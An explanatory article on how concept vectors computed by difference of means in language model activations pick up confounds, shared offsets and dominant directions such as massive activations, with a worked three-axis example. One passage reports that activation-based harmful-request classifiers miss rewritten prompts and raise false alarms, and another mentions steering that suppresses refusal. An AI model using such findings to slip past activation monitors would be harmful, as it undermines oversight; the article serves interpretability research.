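# Separating concept directions from generic variance in language model activations

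## What a concept vector is and how generic variation gets into it

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as fear, refusal or truthfulness. They use it to detect the concept in new text, or to push the model's output toward the concept or away from it. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, call the first use "representation reading" and the second "representation control". To compute the vector, researchers usually run the model on texts that express the concept and texts that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

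Two sets of texts always differ in more than one way, and the subtraction keeps every average difference between them. If the fearful stories in a collection are also shorter than the rest and more often set at night, the "fear" vector partly represents short length and night-time settings. The vector can also include generic variance, which is variation in the model's internal state that occurs whether or not the concept is present.

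### Activations as points in a space

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, a few thousand of them in a mid-sized model, and a stack of layers revises that list one layer after another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the revision at layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

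The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) processes the token's own list of numbers. Each layer adds to this list instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Researchers often average activations over a text's tokens to get a single activation for the whole text.

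An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space or, equivalently, an arrow from the origin to that point. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v is how far h extends along v. It equals the dot product h·v, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the length of v. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both h and v, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular arrows and −1 for opposite ones.

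Projecting many activations onto one direction gives values that scatter around an average. Their variance is the mean squared distance from that average, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by variance. The first, PC1, is the direction of greatest variance, PC2 has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to PC1, and so on.

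The idea that a concept is a direction owes much to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier models assigned to single words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single vector separated male words from female ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this claim as an equation in which the hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept present, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

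The claim holds for some concepts and fails for others. The survey's supporting cases include sentiment, truthfulness and political perspective, but days of the week lie on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. The result can also depend heavily on how the concept is defined. In a model that plays the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they could tell "my" discs from "your" discs with 99% accuracy. A researcher who had tested only black against white might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board. Having an English word for a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has a direction for it, but the subtraction returns a vector either way.

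### What the subtraction keeps

The standard name for the recipe is the difference of means. Write C for the texts with the concept and R for the reference set, the texts against which one computes the vector. Then

v = (mean activation on C) − (mean activation on R)

To see what v contains, take the additive picture at its word and split the activation of a text x into parts:

h(x) = m + a(x)·c + b₁(x)·u₁ + b₂(x)·u₂ + … + e(x)

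The vector m is an offset common to all texts. The direction of the concept is c, and a(x) is the strength with which x expresses it. The directions u₁, u₂ and so on belong to other properties, such as topic, style, length or language, and the b's give their amounts. What remains, e(x), averages out to zero over many texts. Averaging over C, averaging over R and subtracting gives

v = (a_C − a_R)·c + (b₁_C − b₁_R)·u₁ + (b₂_C − b₂_R)·u₂ + … + sampling noise

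where a_C is the average strength of the concept in the population from which the texts of C come, and likewise for the rest. The offset m has gone. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) makes the same observation: any constant cancels in a difference of two means. The term in c is the concept's contribution, and everything else in v is either an average difference in some other property or the accident of which texts one happened to draw. A property need not be absent in order to drop out. It only has to be equally common on both sides. The additive form is an assumption, of course, but the moral hardly depends on it, since whatever differs on average between the two sets ends up in v, additive or not.

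Sampling noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of texts, but an average difference in topic or style settles to a fixed value, so adding more texts won't remove it.

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a concept vector varies with the sample of stories and with the model that wrote them. Two language models wrote matched stories for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, in five languages and ten genres, and the stories of the opposite served as the reference set. Two vectors for the same concept, computed from separate samples of 8 stories per side, had a median cosine of only 0.39–0.47 across three models. The median rose to 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories per side and to 0.994–0.995 with 500, which leaves little sampling noise. But vectors computed from different generators' stories had a cosine of only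 about 0.87, and more stories from the same generator would not close that gap. Some of the gap may be due to style, and some to differences in how the generators portray the same concept, but the two can't be separated using the cosine alone.

In the same experiment, even the unstable 8-story vectors separated unseen stories quite well, with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen story with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen story without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two vectors can point in rather different directions and both separate the stories well, so good separation on texts from the same source is weak evidence that the direction is right.

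### Offset, noisy directions and confounds

Contamination comes in three kinds, and it pays to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

A **shared offset** is the vector m. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes activations as offset from the origin in a consistent direction. The offset can be large. In the last layer of GPT-2, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the overall centre lies 379 units from the origin, while the average position of a token type lies only about 0.3 times that distance from the centre. Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions, can be part of the offset. A difference of means removes whatever part of the offset is constant across the two sets of texts. An offset remains when someone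 uses a plain average instead, or when the two sets go through the model under different conditions, such as one inside a chat template and the other as bare text.

**High-variance directions** add noise to projections onto a concept vector v. If v has even a modest component along a direction in which every text varies a lot, the projection picks up that variation, which swamps the signal. Such components get into v easily because the sampling noise in an average is largest where the variance is largest. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, worked with vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each vector was the average activation on stories about one emotion minus the average across emotions. They then used neutral projection, which removes the parts of a vector that lie along the leading principal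 components of neutral text. This reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in their readings, though their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors.

**Confounds** are the other properties that differ between the concept texts and the reference texts, represented by the terms in u₁, u₂ and so on. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, list topic, writing style and length as the usual confounds, and add that hidden imbalances can remain even when people try to balance the data. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a less obvious confound in a task where a model must decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. If the model's mistakes fall mostly on one of the two answers, a vector for "correct minus incorrect" largely represents a preference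 for one answer label over the other. Sofroniew and colleagues found that confounds unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their readings, and thought that some probably remained after cleaning.

It is not always clear whether a feature is a confound or part of the concept. In the stories that Scherbakov and colleagues used to contrast admitting an error with hiding it, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories on the admitting side and in none on the hiding side. The word could be a confound, or apologising could be part of admitting an error. Across all their pairs, a scorer based only on word counts separated the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986, so a vector could in principle do very well on vocabulary alone. They therefore replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of ten pairs with filler nouns and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten kept a cosine of 0.94–0.98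 with the original, and the worst, for a "utilitarian push", fell to 0.78. This is decent evidence that the directions don't depend on a handful of words, though they could still depend on the rest of the vocabulary, which was unchanged.

A difference of means doesn't always produce a muddled vector. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that it gave a broad mixture of unrelated topics on a set of medical questions. But on a safety dataset, in one layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B, it was more coherent than the average of the vectors that the paper's own method extracted.

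### A running example with three axes

In a toy model with three dimensions, axis 1 represents generic variation, axis 2 writing style and axis 3 the concept. Activations vary independently along the three axes, and neutral text is the reference set.

| Axis | Carries | Neutral mean | Neutral variance | Mean of concept texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | generic variation | 50 | 100 | 52 | 2 |
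| 2 | writing style | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | the concept | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The raw concept vector is the last column, v = (2, 4, 3). The offset of 50 on axis 1 has cancelled, but a difference of 2 remains there, which may be only sampling noise. Two sets of 50 texts from the same source would typically differ by about that much on axis 1, because the standard error of the difference is √(100/50 + 100/50) = 2. On the concept axis, which has a variance of 1, the standard error is only 0.2.

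The angle between v and the concept axis is about 56 degrees, and the largest component of v, 4, is style. The length of v is √(2² + 4² + 3²) = √29, or about 5.39. The concept axis is the unit vector (0, 0, 1), and its dot product with v is 3, so the cosine of the angle is 3/5.39 ≈ 0.56.

How well does v detect the concept? The separation score is the gap between the mean projections of concept texts and reference texts, divided by the standard deviation of the projections on neutral text. The gap is easy, since the two means differ by v itself, and the projection of v onto its own direction is its length, 5.39. For the standard deviation, weight the variance on each axis by the squared entry of v and divide by the squared length:

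(2²·100 + 4²·4 + 3²·1) / 29 = (400 + 64 + 9) / 29 = 473/29 ≈ 16.3

The square root is about 4.04, so the separation score is 5.39/4.04 = 1.33. Axis 1 accounts for 4 of the 29 units of squared length (14%) but 400 of the 473 units of noise (85%).

The pure concept axis would score 3/1 = 3. A vector entirely along writing style would score 4/2 = 2. That is higher than the raw vector's score, so a researcher choosing between those two by separation score alone would pick the style vector.

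In a real model, the true axes are unknown. Activations have thousands of unlabeled dimensions, so a researcher can't compute a figure like the 0.56 in the invented example, which required knowing those axes. A researcher can compute the vector, its separation score on a set of texts, and the variance of neutral activations. Finding out whether the vector represents the concept therefore requires baselines, such as random directions or vectors from scrambled labels, and tests on texts in which the concept and the suspected confound vary independently.

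### What goes wrong in use

In monitoring, a contaminated vector causes false alarms. In the toy model, a text with the style of the concept texts but none of the concept is at (50, 4, 0), and its projection onto v is 16/5.39 ≈ 3.0 above the neutral mean. A text with the full concept but a neutral style, at (50, 0, 3), is only 9/5.39 ≈ 1.7 above it. Any threshold that catches the text with the concept therefore also flags the one without it.

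Real detectors fail in a similar way. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on model activations to recognise harmful requests, and the classifiers were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets. They then had another model rewrite the harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers recognised only 8–37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. On a separate set of safe prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, they raised false alarms on 40–80%. Trained classifiers and differences of means both start from the same kind of contrast between two sets of text, so both are open to confounds.

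Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, so it adds any confound in the vector along with the concept. In the toy model, adding v moves the concept by 3 units and the style by 4, and doubling the strength doubles both. One hypothesis in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) for why steering often disappoints is that a direction entangled with other features changes those features too, and that this risk grows with the steering strength.

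Side effects of steering are common. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three models and found that all of them also shifted untargeted behaviours. Suppressing refusal, for example, lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. The paper makes no claim about the cause. Contaminated vectors could produce these effects, but so would a clean refusal vector if the model uses some of the same internal components for refusal and moral judgement. Side effects were limited in the summarisation experiments of *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), where steering for toxicity also shifted sentiment but had little effect on most other properties.

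Xenos and colleagues provide stronger evidence that confounds do harm, because they planted one on purpose. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, sorted the example instructions into five topics, and built two training sets of equal size for each concept, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each concept vector as the mean for the concept minus the average of all the concept means. With the skewed set, the cosine between the concept vector and the topic direction reached 0.849. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept, fluency and instruction following on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306, a loss of 46%. Removing the topic direction from the vector brought the score back to 0.583. The skewed topic mix very likely caused the loss, since it was the only thing changed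 and removing the topic direction reversed the damage.

Contamination also makes concepts look more alike than they are, most obviously through the shared offset. In the toy model, the neutral mean (50, 0, 0) and the concept mean (52, 4, 3) have a cosine of 0.995 because both are far out along axis 1. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measured the effect in Pythia-160m, a small research model, where the centres of activation clusters had an average pairwise cosine of 0.362. Subtracting the mean reduced the average to 0.002.

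Confounds have the same effect, and subtracting a common mean does not remove it. Suppose a second set of stories, written in the same style, is about the exact opposite of the toy concept and has a mean of (52, 4, −3). The two raw vectors, (2, 4, 3) and (2, 4, −3), have a cosine of 11/29 = 0.38, even though they point in opposite directions on the concept axis.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines vectors meant to capture different kinds of failure in medical question answering. It reports that 88% of each vector aligned with a single common direction, the one separating incorrect from correct answers. When the researchers shuffled the failure labels among the incorrect answers, that share averaged about 63%, so the overlap exceeded what a common reference set alone would produce. Comparing the vectors by cosine would make the kinds of failure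 look nearly identical, mainly because every vector contrasts wrong answers with right ones.

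## Measuring the generic variation in a model's activations

A researcher can measure generic variation before extracting any concept vector, using only the model and some neutral text. The activations should come from the same layer that will be used for the concept texts, and the neutral texts should have the same prompt format and a similar length, because the results depend on all three.

### Offset, variance shares and overlaps

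The simplest measurement compares the length of the mean neutral activation m with the typical distance of an activation from m. In the toy model, m is (50, 0, 0) and the variances on the three axes sum to 105. The typical distance is therefore √105 ≈ 10.2, and m is about five times as long.

Next, subtract m from every activation and compute the principal components of what is left. If λₖ is the variance along component k, that component's share of the variance is

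wₖ = λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

If m is not subtracted, the first component mostly points from the origin to the centre of the data, so its share reflects the offset instead of the variation. It also helps to recompute the offset and the shares without the first token of each text, and again without special tokens (markers that some models' software inserts at the start of a text). A large drop means that a few unusual tokens produced most of the variance.

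Once there is a candidate vector v, its squared overlap with component pₖ is

oₖ = (v·pₖ)² / |v|²

The overlap of v with pₖ is the fraction of v's squared length that lies along pₖ, and the overlaps with all d components sum to 1. A random direction has an overlap of about 1/d with each component, or 0.02% in a model with 4,096 dimensions. For a difference of means, this baseline is too low for high-variance components, because sampling noise adds about λₖ(1/n_C + 1/n_R) to v's squared length along component k, where n_C and n_R are the numbers of concept and reference texts. If PC1 dominates the variance, the difference of means between two random halves of the same neutral corpus would therefore point mostly along PC1.

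In the toy model the principal components are simply the three axes. With 50 texts on each side, the figures are:

| Component | Share of neutral variance | Squared length of v along it | Overlap | Squared length expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 (generic) | 95.2% | 4 | 13.8% | 4 |
| PC2 (style) | 3.8% | 16 | 55.2% | 0.16 |
| PC3 (concept) | 1.0% | 9 | 31.0% | 0.04 |

The part of v along PC1 is no larger than noise would produce. The parts along PC2 and PC3 are at least a hundred times larger than noise would produce, so the two sets of texts do differ along those directions. The table doesn't show which of those differences is the concept.

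The overlaps are also the weights in the earlier noise calculation. The variance of projections onto v is o₁λ₁ + o₂λ₂ + …, so even a small overlap with PC1 can make a detector noisy.

### Where the dominance comes from

This unevenness is called anisotropy, and researchers usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen tokens. The average would be zero if the activations were spread evenly around the origin. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the average is typically far higher than an even spread would plausibly give.

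The best-known way to remove generic variation is All-but-the-Top, which Mu and Viswanath introduced in 2018 for word embeddings. They observed that the embeddings share a common mean and a few dominant directions. Their method subtracts the mean and removes the leading principal components, roughly one for every hundred dimensions.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine similarity into the contributions of individual dimensions. They found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" out of 768 dominated the average in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. The most extreme, in XLNet's final layer, had a mean of 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

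Rogue dimensions distort cosine similarity in two ways. A large constant value inflates every cosine but mostly preserves the ranking of pairs, while a large variance changes which pairs look similar. In the final layer of GPT-2, cosines computed without the top three dimensions explained only 23% of the variance in the original cosines. Subtracting the mean didn't fix this in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it doesn't change the variance. Of the remedies compared, subtracting the mean and then dividing each dimension by its standard deviation gave the similarities that best matched human ratings of word similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that dominant dimensions still distort cosine in a set of nineteen text encoders.

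Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the rogue dimensions responded strongly to the first position in the input and to full stops. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in larger models, with far larger values. They loosely define a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. A short sentence in LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 values at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest exceeds 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive values occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

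In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has massive activations, but in Mistral-7B they also occur at commas and at words such as "and" or "of". Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention although they carry little meaning. Attention determines how much one token draws on another by comparing the first token's "query" vector with the second token's "key" vector. Just before this comparison, the layer rescales each activation to a standard size. If two entries are thousands of times larger than the rest, rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing, and the token becomes a sparse, nearly constant vector, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). Its key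 is then almost the same in every text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that these keys are short but still attract attention because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Recent papers have located the origin of massive activations more precisely. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one early layer, after which the first token's activation has almost the same direction whatever the input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they appear when a single number in the token's input to one feed-forward layer passes a threshold.

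A few such tokens can account for most of the variance in a whole corpus. Suppose that 1% of tokens lie 3,000 units from the mean of the others in one direction, and that the others have a total variance of 2,500 around that mean. The displaced tokens create a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² ≈ 89,100 along that direction, about 97% of the total. They also shift the overall mean by 30 units in the same direction, so PC1 and the offset tend to align. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.949 between the two in Pythia-1.4B.

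### PC1 in current models

Delisle and Tan provide the most detailed measurements of PC1, although their main subject is sparse dictionaries. They measured PC1's share of the variance at the middle layer of nine models, using 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It ranged from 69% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and was between 93% and 97% in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the three larger Pythia models.

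They then recomputed the components on subsets of tokens, using passages of up to 128 tokens. The table gives PC1's share in each case.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
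| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, the first token accounts for nearly all of the dominance, so dropping it leaves little else to remove. Dropping it has almost no effect in Pythia or Qwen, where other tokens must also be responsible. Llama behaves like GPT-2 when its usual start marker is present and like Pythia when it is absent, so changing how the text is fed in can undo a fix that worked before. In Gemma, dropping the first position left 67%, while dropping the special tokens left 15%. The start marker probably wasn't always in the first slot of the array, which is easy to get wrong in code.

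Where position is a poor guide to which activations to drop, length may be a better one. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan dropped every activation more than five times as long as the median. This removed 0.8% of the activations and reduced PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. However, the cutoff needs checking at each layer. At layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced PC1's share from 75% to 8%, but one of twenty times removed almost no activations.

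PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it was 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. In untrained copies of the model, it never rose much above 5%, so PC1's dominance comes from training. The share was also lower for longer passages. In the middle of the same model, it was 88% with 128-token passages, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049, presumably because the massive tokens made up a smaller part of the longer passages. A share reported in a paper may therefore be badly wrong for other texts.

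### Averaging over tokens does not remove it

Concept vectors usually come from text averages, and a single odd token can still noticeably shift such an average because averaging also shrinks the ordinary variation. With the invented figures above, one displaced token in a 100-token text moves the text's average by 3,000/100 = 30 units. The ordinary scatter, typically 50 units per token, would fall to 50/√100 = 5 units if tokens varied independently. Neighbouring tokens are related, so in practice the scatter falls less, but the 30-unit shift is still not negligible.

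If every text had one displaced token and the same length, the subtraction would cancel the shift. But the shift is 60 units in a 50-token text and 30 in a 100-token text. If the concept texts have 50 tokens and the reference texts 100, the difference in length alone adds 30 units to the concept vector along the massive-activation direction. Differences in punctuation can have the same effect in models where full stops or commas have massive activations. The length example is hypothetical, but its assumption that 1% of tokens are displaced is modest. Of the tokens that Delisle and Tan examined, 1.4% had unusually long activations in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B.

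Leaving those tokens out of the average prevents the problem and probably loses little information about content. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on activations averaged over the first 64 tokens. Removing PC1 changed mean accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models, and PC1 alone gave only 38–40%, compared with about 35% expected from guessing. A difference of means involves no training, so unlike a trained classifier, it can't learn to ignore PC1.

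### Generic does not mean unused

The model needs these directions. Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 5.5 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same four activations to their average values did no measurable harm.

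Delisle and Tan found a similar result for PC1 as a whole. They replaced every token's coefficient on PC1 with the average over all tokens, which erases the difference between sink tokens and the rest. The prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61, and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44. When they used the average for each position instead, Llama's loss returned to its original level, but Qwen's was still 4.44. This is consistent with Qwen having massive tokens at less predictable positions.

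Timkey and van Schijndel, however, removed the rogue dimensions from the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet and saw almost no change in the models' predictions. The results are compatible if the dimensions matter mainly for attention, since no attention follows the final layer.

A leading component can also control the format of a model's output. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat multiple-choice questions from the OpenBookQA dataset. They computed principal components from the layer 12 activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the part along the first component (PC1), and let the model continue. The answers became more direct and lost their usual format, including stock openings that begin with "Sure!". By the researchers' count, 62% of the answers changed in their template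 and another 21% in other wording, but 87% kept their meaning. Removing the top three components had a larger effect, and the model began to give a rationale for each option. The same edits at layers 6 and 20 did not have these effects.

The experiment used only one model and one dataset, and the components came from the task's own prompts, so they may have little to do with the massive-activation directions of neutral text. The result is still a good reason to be careful with ablation. Deleting PC1 from a concept vector changes only that vector, whereas deleting it from the activations changes the model's behaviour, possibly in ways unrelated to the concept.

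Ablating a concept vector v that overlaps with PC1 unintentionally does some of this. If an activation is displaced along PC1, ablating v removes a fraction o₁ of that displacement. With the toy overlap of 13.8%, a sink token displaced 3,000 units along PC1 would lose about 414 of them. If the answers then become shorter or lose their opening phrases, the cause could be the PC1 part of v and not the concept. For a concept such as refusal, which partly concerns how answers begin, a format component may be part of the signal.

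### From measurement to remedy

When activations share a large offset, the neutral mean needs to be subtracted before comparing them by cosine similarity. A difference of means doesn't need this correction, because the offset cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

If PC1's share drops sharply without the first position or the special tokens, the remedy is to leave those tokens out of every average and recompute the components on the rest. If the share stays high, the next step is to try a cutoff on activation length. Removing PC1 from v makes most sense when the share remains high after both steps, or when v overlaps with PC1 about as much as expected from noise and collecting more texts is impractical.

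An overlap far above the noise level means that the concept texts and the reference texts differ on average along that component. Researchers should compare the texts' lengths, punctuation and prompt formats before deleting the component, because it might contain part of the concept. In the toy model, the worst contamination comes from style and lies on PC2, so removing PC1 would leave all of it in place. Using reference texts in the same style as the concept texts would remove it.

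## Choosing the texts to subtract

In the running example, the concept texts have a mean of (52, 4, 3) and the neutral texts have a mean of (50, 0, 0), so the largest component of the raw vector (2, 4, 3) is style. Suppose a researcher replaces the neutral texts with ones that share the concept texts' style but still lack the concept. The new neutral mean is (50, 4, 0), and the vector becomes (2, 0, 3). Its length is √13 ≈ 3.61, so its cosine with the concept axis is 3/3.61 ≈ 0.83, up from 0.56. A text with the style but not the concept now projects at the neutral mean, instead of 3.0 above it.

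The separation score gets worse, though. The gap is 3.61 and the variance of the neutral projections is (2²·100 + 3²·1)/13 ≈ 31.5, so the score falls from 1.33 to 3.61/√31.5 ≈ 0.64. This happens because style no longer contributes to the gap, and the noisy axis 1 now makes up 31% of the vector's squared length instead of 14%. A researcher who chose between the two reference sets by separation score would keep the one with the confound.

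### What each reference set cancels

Take sadness as the concept, and write the mean activation on a set of sad stories as

m + g + d + s

In the table, m is the offset common to all text, g is what emotional stories share on average, d is what sets sadness apart from the average emotion, and s stands for the genre, style and topics of the stories. The table shows the vector left after subtracting each of the usual reference sets. The residue r contains sampling noise and any leftover differences in topic, length or wording.

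| Reference set | Resulting vector | What remains besides d and r |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite concept (happy stories) | d − d′ + r | d′, what sets happiness apart, with its sign reversed |
| Mean over sibling concepts (stories about many emotions) | d + r | nothing, but d depends on which siblings are on the list |
| Neutral text of the same genre | g + d + r | g, emotionality in general |
| Broad corpus | g + d + (s − s₀) + r | emotionality, and the stories' genre and style relative to average text, s₀ |
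| List of unrelated words | g + d + k + r | emotionality, and k, the grammar and category of the word "sadness" |
| Matched pairs | d − d′ + r or g + d + r | d′ or g, depending on the partner; r includes whatever else the edit changed |

The offset m cancels in every row, as long as both sets go through the model the same way. Matched pairs are a way of writing the reference texts, and the partner of a sad story can be a happy or neutral story.

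Whether g counts as contamination depends on the task. It helps a detector find sad passages in technical manuals, but it also makes the detector respond to anger and joy. People often overlook the choice of whether to keep g. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a steering toolkit that accepts either opposites of the concept or unrelated texts as negative examples, and applies the same formula to both.

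### Opposites and absences

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with film reviews. A sentence that calls a film wonderful can be paired with one that calls it awful or one that says it lasts two hours. The opposite sentence needs only one new word, but the neutral sentence has to be about something else, here running time, so subtracting it also captures the difference between judging a film and describing it.

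They computed both kinds of vector for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression in five models. They then moved held-out activations the same distance along each vector and measured the change with a classifier that separates the two poles. The vector with the opposite pole as its reference raised the score for the positive pole by 0.294 on average, and the one with a neutral reference raised it by 0.055. The comparison favors the opposite-reference vector, because the classifier measures exactly the contrast used to compute it. Still, the fivefold gap suggests that much of the neutral-reference vector is unrelated to the difference between the poles.

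Subtracting texts from the opposite pole is a poor choice when the aim is to strengthen a concept whichever side of it a text is on. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), the positive mean minus the negative mean had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but 0.16 on negative ones. The reversed vector had a win ratio of 0.72 on negative prompts and 0.21 on positive ones. The paper's alternative is to average both poles and subtract neutral sentences, which gives g + (d + d′)/2 in the notation above. If the poles are true opposites, d′ is close to −d and only g remains, which here means political or evaluative content in general.

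The two papers use the labels "bipolar" and "unipolar" in opposite ways. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call positive minus negative "bipolar", while *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* calls it "unipolar".

### The mean over sibling concepts

Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the mean activations for n emotions and μ̄ their average. The vector for emotion i is then

vᵢ = μᵢ − μ̄

Every emotion contains g, so subtracting the average emotion cancels it, and a high projection onto the sadness vector means "sadder than the average emotion". With neutral text as the reference, g stays in all the vectors and makes them similar. If g has length 2, each d has length 1, and g and the d's are all nearly perpendicular to one another, any two of the vectors have a cosine of about 4/5 = 0.8. Some emotion studies use a neutral reference. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026)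 describes one by Sun and colleagues (not the group that studied massive activations), who subtracted neutral activations from emotion-labelled ones in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models.

Subtracting the sibling mean also forces the vectors to sum to zero:

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = (μ₁ + … + μₙ) − n·μ̄ = 0

Subtracting the mean across all the concepts makes the resulting vectors sum to zero, so each vector is minus the sum of the others, and n vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions. If they all have the same length, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.2 for six emotions and −0.006 for the 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues used. A slightly negative average cosine in a small set therefore follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence that the model represents the emotions as opposites. With n = 2, the cosine is −1 and each vector is half the difference between the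 two means, so subtracting the opposite concept is the smallest case of this method.

The list of siblings affects every vector. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) subtracts the mean over anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Four of the six are unpleasant. Suppose those four score −1 on a pleasantness axis, happiness scores 1 and surprise scores 0. The mean is −0.5, so subtracting it moves surprise from 0 to +0.5. With a different list, the same surprise texts would have produced a different vector. Each entry matters less in a longer list, but the list can still be unbalanced.

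The reference mean includes the concept's own texts, which turns out to be harmless. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut for cases where no matched examples exist: subtract the mean of the full dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour. If those examples make up a fraction f of the dataset, then

μ_C − μ_all = (1 − f)·(μ_C − μ_rest)

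Subtracting the mean of all examples from the mean of those that show a behaviour gives a vector in the same direction as subtracting the mean of only the remaining examples, but shorter. The vector shrinks more for common behaviours than for rare ones, so steering strengths are not comparable across behaviours unless the vectors are rescaled first.

A sibling mean cancels topic and style only if all the siblings have the same mix of topics and styles. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) follows the design of Sofroniew and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. Since each emotion has the same number of stories on each topic, the average contribution of the assigned topics cancels out. Claude was also instructed not to name the emotion in the story.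 Hollowell checked 300 stories by hand and found that none named the emotion and 298 clearly depicted it. The design can't equalise details that the writing model associates with an emotion, such as rain in sad stories.

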